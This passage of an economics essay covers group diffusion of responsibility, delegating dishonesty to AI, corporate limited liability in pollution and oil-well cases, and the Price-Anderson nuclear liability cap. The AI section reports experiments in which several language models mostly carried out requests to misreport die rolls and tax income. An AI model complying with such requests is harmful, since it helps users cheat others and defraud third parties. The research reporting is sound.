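Responsibility can also spread sideways, among people who all make the same choice. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, offered 252 people, mostly students, €10 each to agree to the killing of mice. Of the 124 who each decided alone about one mouse, 46.0% took the money. The other 128 decided at the same time in groups of eight, knowing that eight mice would die if even one member took the money. In this version 58.6% took it, and every group lost all its mice. (The mice were laboratory surplus that would otherwise have died anyway, which subjects learned only afterwards.)

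People may kill more often in groups because they feel less guilty about the deaths, or only because they think refusing will not prevent them. Falk and colleagues separate these explanations with a calculation. Let c be a subject's moral cost from the deaths of eight mice, measured in multiples of the value of €10, and let p be the chance that all seven others refuse. Taking the money is worth 1 − c. Refusing it is worth −(1 − p)c, since the mice may die anyway. The subject therefore takes the money if c is at most 1/p. Someone with a moral cost of 3, equivalent to €30, refuses when deciding alone but takes the money in a group if p is a third or less, even though they care just as much about the mice.

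Subjects who gave lower estimates of p were more likely to take the money, which fits this account. They gave these estimates after choosing, so they might have invented them as excuses, but the evidence suggests otherwise. People making excuses would have underestimated p, but the median estimate was 10%, while the true value, given how many people refused, was about 0.2%. In a second experiment, 87 outside observers made estimates similar to those of the people deciding. About 18% of subjects who were certain that their choice would not matter refused the money anyway.

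The second experiment replaced the mice with a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. Of the people deciding alone, 39.7% took €10 for themselves instead, compared with 58.3% of those in groups of eight. When the groups played again after learning that someone had destroyed their donation, their share rose by another 12.5 percentage points, while the share among people deciding alone hardly changed. In a version where members chose one after another, about 95% took the money once somebody before them had done so. Tan's rivals reason in the same way when each expects the other to deploy.

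Feess, Kerzenmacher and Muehlheusser (2021), in *Moral transgressions by groups*, object that comparing individuals with groups in this way cannot isolate guilt, because the financial incentives differ. A group member who refuses may give up €10 without preventing the harm. The researchers had groups of three vote on whether to take $1.50 from a charity for critically ill children and split it equally. Taking the money required one, two or three votes, depending on the version. They asked one member for a vote for each possible number of favorable votes from the other two, and counted only the cases in which that member's vote decided the outcome.

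This made the voter's choice decisive and kept the gain at 50 cents. Willingness to take the money still rose with the number of votes required, which suggests that people feel less guilty when others share the decision. The effect weakened when random votes replaced those of the other two members, so part of it came from the others' power to stop the transgression. Voters were also more willing to take the money when the others favored it, even if those opinions had no influence on the result. Requiring more signatures for a risky decision may therefore make each person more willing to sign, although it also gives more people the power to block it.

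### Delegating dishonesty to AI

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) contains the largest set of experiments on AI. In the first study, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned 1 cent for each point they reported. Some reported the rolls themselves, while the rest had to leave the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways. A second study, with 801 people, made delegation optional, and the results below cover those who chose it.

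| How the rolls were reported | What the participant had to do | Honest participants, both studies |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Enter each roll | about 95% |
| Explicit rules | State what to report for each of the six faces | about 75% |
| Training data | Pick an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set of examples | about 50% |
| Vague goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

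Köbis and colleagues had predicted that honesty would fall when people could get the program to cheat without saying how. They had not expected the drop from 95% to 75% under explicit rules, where a participant who wanted to cheat had to spell out the lie. Delegation seems to have made cheating easier even when participants could not give vague instructions.

The 15% figure depends partly on how Köbis and colleagues classified answers. The dial had seven settings, and only the one at the accuracy end counted as honest, so someone who set it one notch away counted as a partial cheat. But the main results also held when they compared the reported numbers instead of sorting participants into categories, and when they changed the labels on the dial.

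Their explanation, that vagueness lowers the moral cost, has weaker support than the result. They asked participants about guilt and other moral emotions and found no clear pattern. They had also predicted that more people would delegate when the instructions could be vague, but about half delegated whatever the method. People used vague instructions when they had them but did not seek them out. In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, by contrast, delegation became much more common when people had a punishment to avoid.

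In the third study, each of 390 participants wrote one set of instructions for a person and one for a chatbot, and later stated what they had wanted each to report. By their own account, participants asked for some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions. The study found no clear evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked people.

Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to carry out the written instructions and paid them for matching what the writer wanted, but many still refused to cheat. The language models they tested (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) mostly complied. When the instructions called for reporting all sixes, Llama did so in 79% of cases and the other three in 98%.

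A fourth study repeated the comparison with a tax task. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then declared their income for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. This time, they intended machine delegates to declare slightly less of their income than human delegates, 82.9% on average against 85.0%. Across both tasks, human delegates carried out roughly 25% to 40% of requests for complete cheating, and machines roughly 60% to 95%. So even if principals are no more dishonest with machines than with people, more of their dishonest requests succeed with machines. Easier delegation would also increase the number of requests.

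Warnings reduced the machines' compliance, but the type that would be easiest to apply widely was not the most effective. A general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness left three of the four models cheating in most die-roll cases. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added at the end of the user's instruction, worked on all four. But a user who wants the machine to cheat has no reason to add it, and a firm would need a different ban for each task. All four models date from 2023 and 2024, so these rates do not describe current systems. The findings on refusals by human delegates are less likely to be out of date.

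The second and fourth studies are replications, though by the same team. Experiments on generosity and cooperation have given more reassuring results. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, a 2025 experiment, participants handed about 41% of their decisions to a language model when they could do so secretly, and payoffs were no lower than when everyone knew they were dealing with a person. Participants also treated partners who chose to delegate no worse than partners whose decisions were randomly assigned to the model. An earlier experiment, *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022), found that delegation made people more prosocial in a game where a group must cooperate to avoid a shared loss. So delegating to AI does not make people more selfish in general. Köbis and colleagues' result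 concerns tasks in which a person can gain by having the machine lie.

Machines might also change moral behavior without making anyone feel less bad about acting immorally. In the theoretical model of *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), each person's preferences stay fixed during an interaction, but AI agents change the payoffs that people with those preferences receive. Over time, this changes how common each set of preferences is in the population.

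### From individuals to firms

The sums in these experiments were small. Köbis and colleagues' ten rolls added up to 35, so a participant who reported every roll as a six gained only 25 cents by lying. Scruples that stop someone from taking 25 cents, or even €10, may have little effect when the gain is the profit from a new product. The subjects also chose to lie, or to take money that they knew might lead to an animal's death, whereas a firm that deploys a risky system usually hopes that no harm will follow.

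A firm also has lawyers, who can tell it whether delegation changes what it owes. Under vicarious liability, an employer remains liable for a task it hands to an employee, whereas the receivers in Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment spared A. Köbis and colleagues point out that instructions to a machine may leave more evidence than a conversation between colleagues. That evidence would make a court more likely to hold the firm liable. Shareholders may press for profit without knowing how the firm earns it, but managers who would personally face blame may be more cautious than the firm's expected liability alone would make them.

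Anecdotes from business describe similar behavior. Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer who helped hide Enron's losses, later said that the company would have found someone else had he refused, but that this was no excuse. Falk and colleagues cite the remark as an example of the reasoning in their groups. Bartling and Fischbacher describe a consulting firm, the McShane Group, that advertised temporary executives who would make unpopular decisions and then leave, so that the permanent managers could start "untainted" by the resentment. A client that hires such an executive may escape some of the blame, but it must still pay any damages it legally owes.

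## Chemical plants and Texas oil wells: firms that could not be made to pay

A company can limit both the damages it pays and the blame it takes by putting its hazardous work in a subsidiary. The law treats the subsidiary as a separate company whose owner has limited liability, so the parent can lose its investment but does not owe the subsidiary's debts. Suppose a parent worth $10 billion puts a chemical plant in a subsidiary with assets of $50 million. If the plant contaminates land that costs $200 million to clean up, the subsidiary goes bankrupt, the parent loses $50 million and other people bear the remaining $150 million. In the earlier formula, A is only $50 million, even though the parent controls the safety budget and is worth 200 times as much.

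Two changes in American law help show how much this matters. In 1998 the Supreme Court made it harder to hold parent companies liable for their subsidiaries' pollution. In 2001 Texas passed a law that made it harder for oil and gas drillers to leave their clean-up costs to the state. These changes come closer to an experiment than a comparison of rich and poor firms would, because such firms differ in many other ways.

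### The Bestfoods ruling

Congress passed the Superfund law in 1980, after chemicals seeped out of an old industrial dump at Love Canal, in New York State. The law lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) charge polluters for cleaning up a toxic site, even one that closed long ago. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) cites an average cost of $43 million per site. The agency sought far more, $4.8 billion, from the chemical company Lyondell, which filed for bankruptcy, and recovered only a fraction of it.

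Superfund applies to the "owners or operators" of a site, but Congress did not say when a parent company counts as the operator of its subsidiary's plant. The federal appeals courts, each of which covers a group of states called a circuit, adopted three different tests:

- In three circuits, a parent was an operator if it had the power to control the subsidiary.
- In four circuits, it had to have used that power, for example by taking part in daily operations.
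- In the other four, it was liable only if a court could "pierce the corporate veil", which means disregarding the separation between the two companies because of fraud or a similar abuse.

In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the first two tests. A parent is now liable as an operator only if it ran the polluting facility itself. Ordinary supervision, such as appointing the subsidiary's directors or approving its budget, is not enough. The ruling gave parents new protection in seven circuits and changed little in the four that already used the narrow test.

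Akey and Appel compared plants in these two groups of circuits from 1994 to 2003. Their data cover 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. They compared plants with the same parent and plants that used the same chemicals, so that neither a company-wide policy nor a change in demand for a chemical would distort the result. They focused on waste released into the ground, the main target of Superfund.

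In the five years after the ruling, toxic ground emissions at the affected plants rose by 5% to 9% relative to the other plants. The rise was about 17% at plants whose parent company was publicly traded. Plants without a parent company, which had nothing to gain from the ruling, showed no increase. This makes it less likely that local economic conditions explain the result.

The affected plants also did less to prevent pollution. Improvements to the production process, such as modifying equipment, became 15% to 17% less common, or as much as 35% by some estimates. Cleaner operating practices, such as better record keeping, did not change. Akey and Appel also found no clear change in output or employment, so the extra pollution does not seem to have come from extra production.

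Both effects were concentrated in subsidiaries with below-median credit scores, as Shavell's theory of judgment-proof injurers predicts. A solvent subsidiary pays for its own clean-up, so the parent's liability makes no difference. The ruling may also have made subsidiaries financially weaker. The share with a high-risk credit score rose by about one percentage point, from an average of 4.3%, perhaps because parents left less money in them. Akey and Appel advise caution in comparing weaker and stronger firms, because the affected and unaffected plants within each group also differed in other ways.

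### A dispute over the numbers

The rise in emissions is less certain than it looks. About 85% of the records show no ground emissions, and a few show very large ones. Akey and Appel handled this unevenness by analyzing the logarithm of one plus the number of pounds released. Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw (2022), in *Count (and Count-Like) Data in Finance*, show that this common method gives results with no clear meaning in pounds and can get the direction of an effect wrong. The 5% to 9% figure is the estimated change in the logarithm (0.047 to 0.086) divided by the logarithm's average value (0.90), so it is not a percentage of the pounds released.

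Cohn and colleagues reran one of the regressions on the same data with a Poisson model, which directly estimates the proportional change in average pounds. The estimate changed from 0.047 to −0.050, which corresponds to a fall of about 5% in average pounds. Its standard error is 0.138, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 27% to a rise of about 25%. That range includes a rise of 5% to 9%, but the new estimate gives no evidence for one. The Poisson model leaves out cases in which a plant never released the chemical into the ground, but this does not explain the disagreement, because the logarithmic method gives an even larger estimate, 0.118, on the same smaller sample.

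Some of Akey and Appel's other results do not depend on the logarithm, and Cohn and colleagues did not retest them. Plants with publicly traded parents became about three percentage points more likely to release a given chemical into the ground at all. The fall in abatement does not depend on the logarithm either, because the data record only whether a plant made an improvement, and it is therefore the firmer finding. In 1997 the affected plants reported process improvements in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.1% at the other plants. The ruling seems to have removed at least half of that lead, which fits the idea that liability had been encouraging abatement. The weakness of this evidence is that a group that starts ahead may also fall back toward the average for unrelated reasons.

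Despite these doubts, a comparison based on a court ruling can show more than a correlation between pollution and the number of corporate layers above a plant, because companies choose their own structures. A company that expects a plant to be dirty has good reason to put more layers between that plant and its own assets. In that case, the pollution would explain the layers, and removing a layer would not make the plant cleaner. Large industrial groups may also have both more layers and dirtier processes. In the Bestfoods comparison, the Supreme Court changed the parents' liability for clean and dirty plants alike.

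### Texas requires drillers to post bonds

When an oil or gas well stops producing, its operator has to plug it to keep it from contaminating groundwater. Plugging costs money and brings in none, so an operator with few other assets may abandon the well. Regulators call these orphan wells. The Pulitzer Center (2021) reported a Texas estimate of $303 million to clean up 6,000 abandoned wells, or about $50,000 each. In the late 1990s, a fifth of the state's operators had revenue of less than $27,000 a year.

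Bankruptcy does not legally cancel the duty to plug a well. IEEFA, an energy research institute, points out that clean-up obligations have high priority among the claims on a bankrupt company. But that priority does little for the state if the company has nothing left, as one analyst notes in DeSmog's *With Bankruptcies Mounting*.

In June 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every operator to provide financial security. An operator could post cash, obtain a letter of credit or buy a bond, under which an insurer promises to pay if the operator does not. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers based their prices on a driller's safety record and ability to cover environmental costs. A careless or nearly insolvent firm would therefore pay more. The amounts were small, with McFarland's *RRC Sunset Review Part III* putting the bond for an operator with one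 to ten wells at $25,000, under a scale the state last revised in 1991. Even so, posting $25,000 in cash would have taken the smallest operators about a year's revenue.

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied what happened after the rule took effect in March 2002. Each firm had to comply only when it next renewed its annual license. The state regulator had assigned the renewal months, and firms could not change them, so Boomhower could compare firms that already had bonds with similar firms that did not yet need them.

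Many small firms left the industry. The figures below, from Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*, show the percentage of firms that left each year. Each year runs from March to February.

| Size of firm | 2000 | 2001 (law passed) | 2002 (bonds required) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 10.0 | 16.5 | 28.3 | 8.4 |
| Second fifth | 8.4 | 9.9 | 22.1 | 6.6 |
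| Middle fifth | 6.0 | 8.2 | 13.5 | 5.3 |
| Fourth fifth | 5.0 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 4.7 |
| Largest fifth | 5.3 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 4.3 |
| All firms | 6.7 | 9.2 | 14.9 | 5.5 |

Some of the firms that left in 2002 might have left within a few years anyway, since the exit rate afterward fell below its earlier level. But a national slump does not explain the jump in exits. Boomhower estimated that the exit rate rose by 7.5 percentage points when Louisiana's oil and gas firms were used as a comparison group, slightly more than the 6.6 points estimated from the Texas data alone.

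Oil and gas output at the smallest 80% of firms fell by about 5% when they became subject to the bond requirement. License renewals in the surrounding years had no measurable effect on output. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Sales of drilling leases give some idea of how this happened. Among the smallest 60% of firms, 15.6% of leases changed hands in the year the rule took effect, compared with 9.0% in the surrounding years. For their high-quality leases, the rate rose from 3.9% to 12.8%. A good lease can attract a buyer able to obtain a bond. The production that disappeared altogether was high-cost, and Boomhower suggests it may have cost society more than it was worth.

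The environmental improvements were larger than the fall in output:

| Outcome | Change after the law |
|---|---|
| Orphan wells per lease, all departing firms | −65% |
| Orphan wells per lease, smallest 80% of departing firms | −76% |
| Violations of water protection rules, all firms | −25% |
| Violations of water protection rules, smallest 80% of firms | −33% |
| Well blowouts per active drilling rig, statewide | −69% |

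Departing firms left about 16 orphan wells a month before the rule and about three afterward. Violations hardly changed among large drillers, who could already pay for the damage they did. This is good evidence that the rule was responsible, because a general improvement in drilling technology would probably have helped large firms too.

The result for blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes from a well out of control, is weaker. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual firms, so it is unclear whether small drillers caused the improvement. Using Louisiana as a comparison reduces the estimated fall to 51%, with a margin of error that runs from almost no fall to an almost total one. McFarland describes the bond as security for plugging wells. If it covered nothing else, drillers paid no more for a blowout than before, and any effect on blowouts must have come from insurers' scrutiny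 of safety records or the departure of careless firms.

The dates also leave some room for doubt, because Boomhower measures violations and blowouts from June 2001, when the law passed, but no firm needed a bond under it until March 2002. Firms may have improved early to qualify for cheaper cover. Boomhower checked the other oil and gas rules that Texas changed in 2001 and 2002 and found them mostly procedural.

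### Selling wells to firms that cannot pay

The bonds reduced the problem but did not end it. At an estimated cost of about $50,000 a well, an operator with ten wells would owe about $500,000 for plugging, 20 times its bond. The Pulitzer Center found that bonds covered only a sixth of Texas's clean-up costs in 2015.

An operator can also delay the cost of plugging a well by keeping it producing a small amount of oil. The Texas Tribune's *Low-producing oil wells cause headaches for Texas landowners* (2026) reports that a well can keep its active status by producing one barrel a month for 12 months. About two-thirds of the state's active oil wells, or 99,000, produce less than 10 barrels a day. In 2025 a Republican state senator proposed deadlines for plugging wells, but a Senate panel told him to rethink the bill, according to the Tribune's *A Republican effort to set deadlines to plug orphan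 wells in Texas* (2025).

Rich companies can reduce their liability by selling hazardous assets to poor ones. Ringleb and Wiggins argued in 1990 that the threat of very large liabilities leads companies to move dangerous stages of production into separate firms. A concentration of small firms in hazardous work does not prove this, because they may be there for other reasons. In Texas, for example, small firms specialize in low-producing leases, and Boomhower's model assumes that they have lower overhead costs than large firms. Such leases might suit them even if every firm had to pay for its own clean-up. The rush of firms to leave when Texas required bonds is better evidence that they were there partly to avoid liability.

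Macey, Baer and Drall (2026), in *Too Liable To Regulate*, describe a recent case in which a buyer of oil and gas wells seems unable to pay to plug them. When they collected their data, Diversified Energy owned roughly 68,000 wells, more than the next five producers combined. It had bought about a quarter of them from major producers, including Chevron and EQT. About 23,000 of the wells produced no gas between 2021 and 2023. Macey and colleagues estimate that plugging all of Diversified's wells would cost $3.3 billion to $3.8 billion, while its revenue in 2023 was $1.05 billion. Landowners have sued, alleging that EQT sold wells it knew Diversified could not afford to plug.

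Regulators have not pressed Diversified to plug its wells quickly. Under a 2021 agreement with Pennsylvania, the company must plug 50 wells a year there. At that pace, plugging its existing wells in the state would take about 740 years. Macey and colleagues suggest that regulators hold back because strict enforcement could bankrupt the company and leave the state with the bill. If Macey and colleagues are right, a firm that clearly cannot pay is also less likely to face a demand for payment, so the chance of being held liable, q, depends on the firm's assets, A, whereas the basic formula treats the two as independent.

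Insurers, too, can be unable to pay. Indemnity National underwrites about 70% of West Virginia's coal mine clean-up bonds. It grew as stronger insurers left the shrinking industry. When a major mine operator it had bonded laid off its workforce in 2020, state regulators chose not to collect on the bonds because doing so would probably have bankrupted Indemnity. A law that requires insurance therefore also has to ensure that the insurer can pay.

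### From routine pollution to rare disasters

The Bestfoods evidence is mainly about care. The affected plants took fewer precautions but produced no more goods, and Akey and Appel suggest this is because clean-up and abatement costs are often fixed. A cost that stays the same however much a plant produces gives its owner no reason to change output, though it could still affect whether a new plant is worth building. The study measures changes within existing plants, so it cannot show whether companies opened more hazardous ones after the ruling.

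In Texas, the law changed both care and activity, and Boomhower's data do not fully separate the two effects. Some small drillers may have become more careful, but violations also fell because drillers with the worst records left. Liability changed who did the drilling more than it changed how much drilling took place. The basic model misses this effect because it has only one firm.

Neither case involved a catastrophe. Every well eventually needs plugging, and a state can estimate the cost from thousands of earlier jobs. Contaminated land is less predictable, but the EPA has cleaned up enough of it to know what a typical site costs. Like a disaster caused by an autonomous system, though, these harms fall largely on outsiders, can cost more than everything the responsible firm owns, and may need to be paid for after the firm has gone.

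Limited assets should distort decisions more when the possible harm is larger, but the size of the effects in Texas is a poor guide to how liability would affect the risk of a rare disaster. A driller knows that its wells will eventually have to be plugged, whereas managers may ignore a one-in-a-thousand accident even if their firm could pay for it. Of the harms in these studies, blowouts are the most similar to such an accident, but the evidence on them is the weakest.

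The Texas remedy would also be harder to apply to autonomous systems. Insurers could look up a driller's past violations before setting a price, but a firm deploying a new kind of system has no comparable record. Macey and colleagues recommend bonds that cover the full cost of clean-up from the start. That would mean setting aside about $50,000 for an ordinary Texas well, but for an accident that has never happened, an insurer would have to estimate both how likely it is and how much damage it would do.

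## Nuclear power: a legal ceiling on accident damages

Insurers faced this problem in the 1950s, when the US government wanted private companies to build nuclear power plants. Reactors could make large profits, but an accident could do more damage than any company could pay for, and nobody had run enough reactors to know how likely one was. National Geographic reports that insurers were unwilling to take on the uncertainty. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), the insurance available also left companies worried about claims larger than their own resources.

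The utility in Shavell's example builds its nuclear plant because it has little to lose. The real companies probably held back from nuclear power because they already had profitable businesses, and a single reactor accident could have bankrupted them. Limited assets don't always encourage dangerous activity, because a firm with much to lose may avoid even a small chance of ruin.

Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. According to *The Price-Anderson Act*, a report to Congress by Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021), the law was meant to ensure that accident victims could collect compensation and to remove the threat of enormous claims that kept private companies out. At the time, insurers were willing to provide $60 million of cover, and the government promised up to $500 million more. The Act limited total liability to the combined $560 million.

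### Who pays after an accident

Owners of large reactors now provide all the guaranteed money themselves. The table uses amounts from the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). (The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses US reactors.)

| Source of money | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
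| Private insurance | The insurer of the plant where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Shared payments | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge of 5% on the shared payments | The same owners | $0.75 billion |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Whoever Congress decides | No fixed amount |

American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of companies, sells all the private insurance. In 2025 the average premium for a plant with one reactor was about $1.1 million. Owners pay nothing into the second layer until an accident exhausts the first, and then they pay no more than $24.7 million per reactor each year. Victims might therefore wait more than six years for the full sum.

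As the number of reactors grew, these shared payments replaced the government's guarantee, which effectively ended for large reactors in November 1982, when the NRC licensed the 80th. Reactors below 100 megawatts still have a liability limit of $560 million, and the government covers damage above their insurance, up to that limit.

If damages exceed the ceiling, Congress must decide whether to provide more money, and the Act does not specify where it would come from. Congress originally expected the protection to last ten years. In 2024 it extended the Act by 40 years, to December 31, 2065. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021), the NRC had recommended an extension of only ten years, mainly because companies were about to introduce new reactor designs.

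The Act also channels liability, meaning it directs the cost of all claims to one party. A reactor's owner must assume all liability to the public, even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident. Ordinary property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so insurers don't have to cover the same accident separately for several companies.

After a severe release of radiation, owners must also give up most of their legal defenses, which makes them close to strictly liable. For smaller releases, three federal circuits protect companies that followed federal safety rules from victims' claims, but the Eighth Circuit still lets victims sue under state standards of care. In May 2026 the Supreme Court declined to resolve this disagreement, as reported in the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Leaves Door Open to State-Law-Based Tort Liability for Nuclear Licensees* (2026).

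Fear of liability still affects investment. *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (nuclear-news, 2026), citing the Financial Times, describes a delay in Japanese funding for small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama. US officials had assured the lenders that they would not be liable for a meltdown, but had not put this in writing.

### What the ceiling is worth

A reactor owner gains from the ceiling because it does not have to insure against damage above the ceiling. The fair premium for that insurance is each accident's chance of happening times its damage above the ceiling, added up over all accidents that would exceed the ceiling. Economists usually state this premium per reactor-year, meaning one reactor for one year.

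Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, inferred these chances from insurance premiums. Horst (2006) sets out the calculation in *The Economics of Nuclear Power*. In 1984 owners paid about $400,000 a year for the first $160 million of cover, and Dubin and Rothwell treated $280,000 of that as expected losses. The NRC put the chance of a worst-case accident, causing $10 billion in property damage, at 8 in 10 million per reactor-year. Dubin and Rothwell fitted a probability curve to these two figures and used it to calculate the expected damage above the ceiling.

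Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) found that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten. Horst later found that both estimates left a term out of the probability formula. The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* (2008) instead combined government studies of how often accidents might happen and how much harm they would do.

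| Estimated value per reactor-year | Before the ceiling rose in 1988 | Afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell | $60 million | $22 million |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | $13.3 million | $2.3 million |
| Horst, same method with both errors corrected | $33,000 | $3,000 |
| Horst, fewer accidents but a $500 billion worst case | $5.1 million | $3.2 million |
| Congressional Budget Office | – | $600,000 |

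A rough check supports Horst's correction. The 1988 amendments raised the ceiling to about $7 billion, so a $10 billion accident would exceed it by only $3 billion. For the subsidy to be worth $22 million a year, each reactor would need to have at least a 0.7% chance per year of an accident above the ceiling. A fleet of 100 reactors would then have about seven such accidents every decade.

The corrected method still gives implausible results. It implies that each reactor has a 6.8% chance per year of causing more than $1 million in off-site damage, which would mean six or seven such accidents a year across the US fleet. The $10 billion worst case also left out deaths and injuries. When Horst assumed fewer accidents but kept that worst case, the estimate for 2003 was $12,000. Raising the worst case to $500 billion increased the estimate to $3.4 million.

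In 1992, the Energy Information Administration, a federal agency, valued the subsidy at roughly $30 million per reactor per year, according to Grist. This figure adds little because, as the campaign group NIRS notes, the agency relied on Dubin and Rothwell's analysis.

The Congressional Budget Office's figures are also not quite consistent. The office assumed that a $500 billion accident would happen three times in every 100 million years, for an expected cost of $15,000 a year. An expected cost of $600,000 a year would require odds 40 times as high. The office warned against treating its estimate as precise, and calculated that even $6 million a year would add only 1% to the cost of nuclear electricity.

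If only one kind of accident can exceed today's $16.3 billion ceiling, and it does damage D with a yearly probability p per reactor, then the ceiling is worth p × (D − $16.3 billion) per reactor-year. Its value is therefore proportional to the probability of that accident.

| Yearly chance per reactor | Basis | Value if D is $200 billion | Value if D is $500 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 100 million | Congressional Budget Office's stated odds | $5,500 | $14,500 |
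| 8 in 10 million | NRC's worst case from 1985 | $147,000 | $387,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | Illustration | $1.8 million | $4.8 million |
| 1 in 19,000 | Any damage to a reactor core | $9.7 million | $25 million |

The last row is an upper extreme. Arceneaux and colleagues give a 5% chance of core damage over ten years, or about 1 in 19,000 per reactor-year if the estimate covers all 94 operating reactors. Many such accidents would do little harm outside the plant.

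Insurance premiums cannot show which row is right, because insurers do not know the odds either. In the magazine Regulation (2002), Anthony Heyes called both published estimates, including his own, "at best, unreliable and, at worst, deeply flawed". Even a correct figure for expected damage might understate what the ceiling is worth to investors, since without it they may be unable to buy the extra insurance they would need at a fair price, or at all.

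### Whether the ceiling makes operators less careful

The $16.3 billion ceiling applies to the industry as a whole. Insurance covers the first $500 million for the owner of the damaged plant. After that, like every other owner, it owes at most $165.9 million per reactor, including the surcharge. Suppose a utility worth $10 billion has one reactor, and an accident there causes $20 billion in damage. Under ordinary liability, the utility would go bankrupt and the victims would collect $10 billion, plus any insurance. Under the Act, they would collect $16.3 billion, but the utility would pay only about $166 million of it, so it would have less reason to prevent the accident.

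Defenders of the Act emphasize the compensation it provides to victims. Atomic Insights' *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"* cites Rothwell's later argument that bankruptcy would leave victims with less. Critics, including Heyes, emphasize the weaker incentive to take care. Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S* (2016) points out that pooling gives owners no financial reason to consider hazards specific to their plant or its location. Some evidence supports this. According to Horst, Dubin and Rothwell found no sign that plants in densely populated areas moved faster to improve safety, though an accident there would harm more people.

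Operators do have their own property to protect. Horst reports that after a near-accident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, the NRC fined the owner about $6 million, while repairs and replacement electricity reportedly cost hundreds of millions. But an owner that loses its whole plant loses about the same amount whether the damage outside is $1 billion or $500 billion, so its own losses give it no extra reason to prevent the worst accidents.

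Other organizations also watch the operators. The main example in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which the industry inspects its own plants and shares safety practices. A mutual insurer, owned by the utilities it covers, requires its members to belong to INPO. When one utility ignored INPO's warnings, INPO shared them with the company's board and the NRC, which led to the dismissal of the chief executive and chief operating officer. American Nuclear Insurers also sends engineers to inspect plants and make recommendations to the owners.

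The shared payments are probably only a small part of the reason for this cooperation. If each of the 95 reactors had a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of an accident that used up the whole second layer, an owner would expect to pay only about $158,000 per reactor each year. The industry also had shared payments before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, though much smaller ones of about $5 million per reactor, but it founded INPO only after the accident. Trout gives other reasons why self-regulation worked, including peer pressure, the constant threat of government action, and the risk that one company's accident could destroy public trust in all of them.

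Licensing can also make up for weak liability. In Horst's theoretical model, a lower liability limit can make accidents less likely. The limit saves owners money, and a regulator can require them to spend it on safety without driving them out of business. Heyes doubted that regulators could supervise plants closely enough to prevent all corner-cutting. AIER (2026), a free-market research institute, recommends repealing the Act and leaving both safety and insurance regulation to private firms. The US record does not show which arrangement works best, because operators have faced the ceiling, compulsory insurance and licensing together.

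### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

The system paid out after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses and later reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, insurers had paid about $71 million, including $29 million for expenses such as legal costs. Cleaning up the plant cost about $973 million. The accident caused no detectable health effects. No US accident has exhausted the first layer of insurance.

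The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan caused far more damage. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that damages to the public exceeded $90 billion. Arceneaux and colleagues give a total above $200 billion, which seems to include the cost of cleaning up the site. The Japanese government had to help pay.

If a similar accident in the United States caused releases from three reactors at one site, the combined liability ceiling would be $47.8 billion, because the shared payments would apply once for each reactor. On the lower estimate, Congress would have to decide what to do about more than $42 billion in damages above that ceiling. Earth Track, a critic of energy subsidies, adds that the promised funds are worth less than they appear because owners pay over several years, and that the pool shrinks when reactors close.

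Three Mile Island shows that the first layer can pay quickly for a limited accident. The second layer has never been used, and nobody knows whether reactor owners could pay promptly while the public was demanding that other reactors close.

### A nuclear model for AI

Trout proposes similar rules for the developers of the most advanced AI models. The rules would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. The law might identify these events by the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, the involvement of weapons such as biological agents, or harm to critical infrastructure.

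The developer alone would be strictly liable, up to a ceiling well above what it could pay by itself, and would have to carry insurance. Trout argues that the most successful developers may be those that most underestimate the risks, and that a premium would make them pay for those risks in advance. Insurers would have little past data, so Trout expects them to study how accidents might happen, inspect developers and fund safety research. They would probably have to pool their resources, which would stop them from competing for customers by relaxing their standards.

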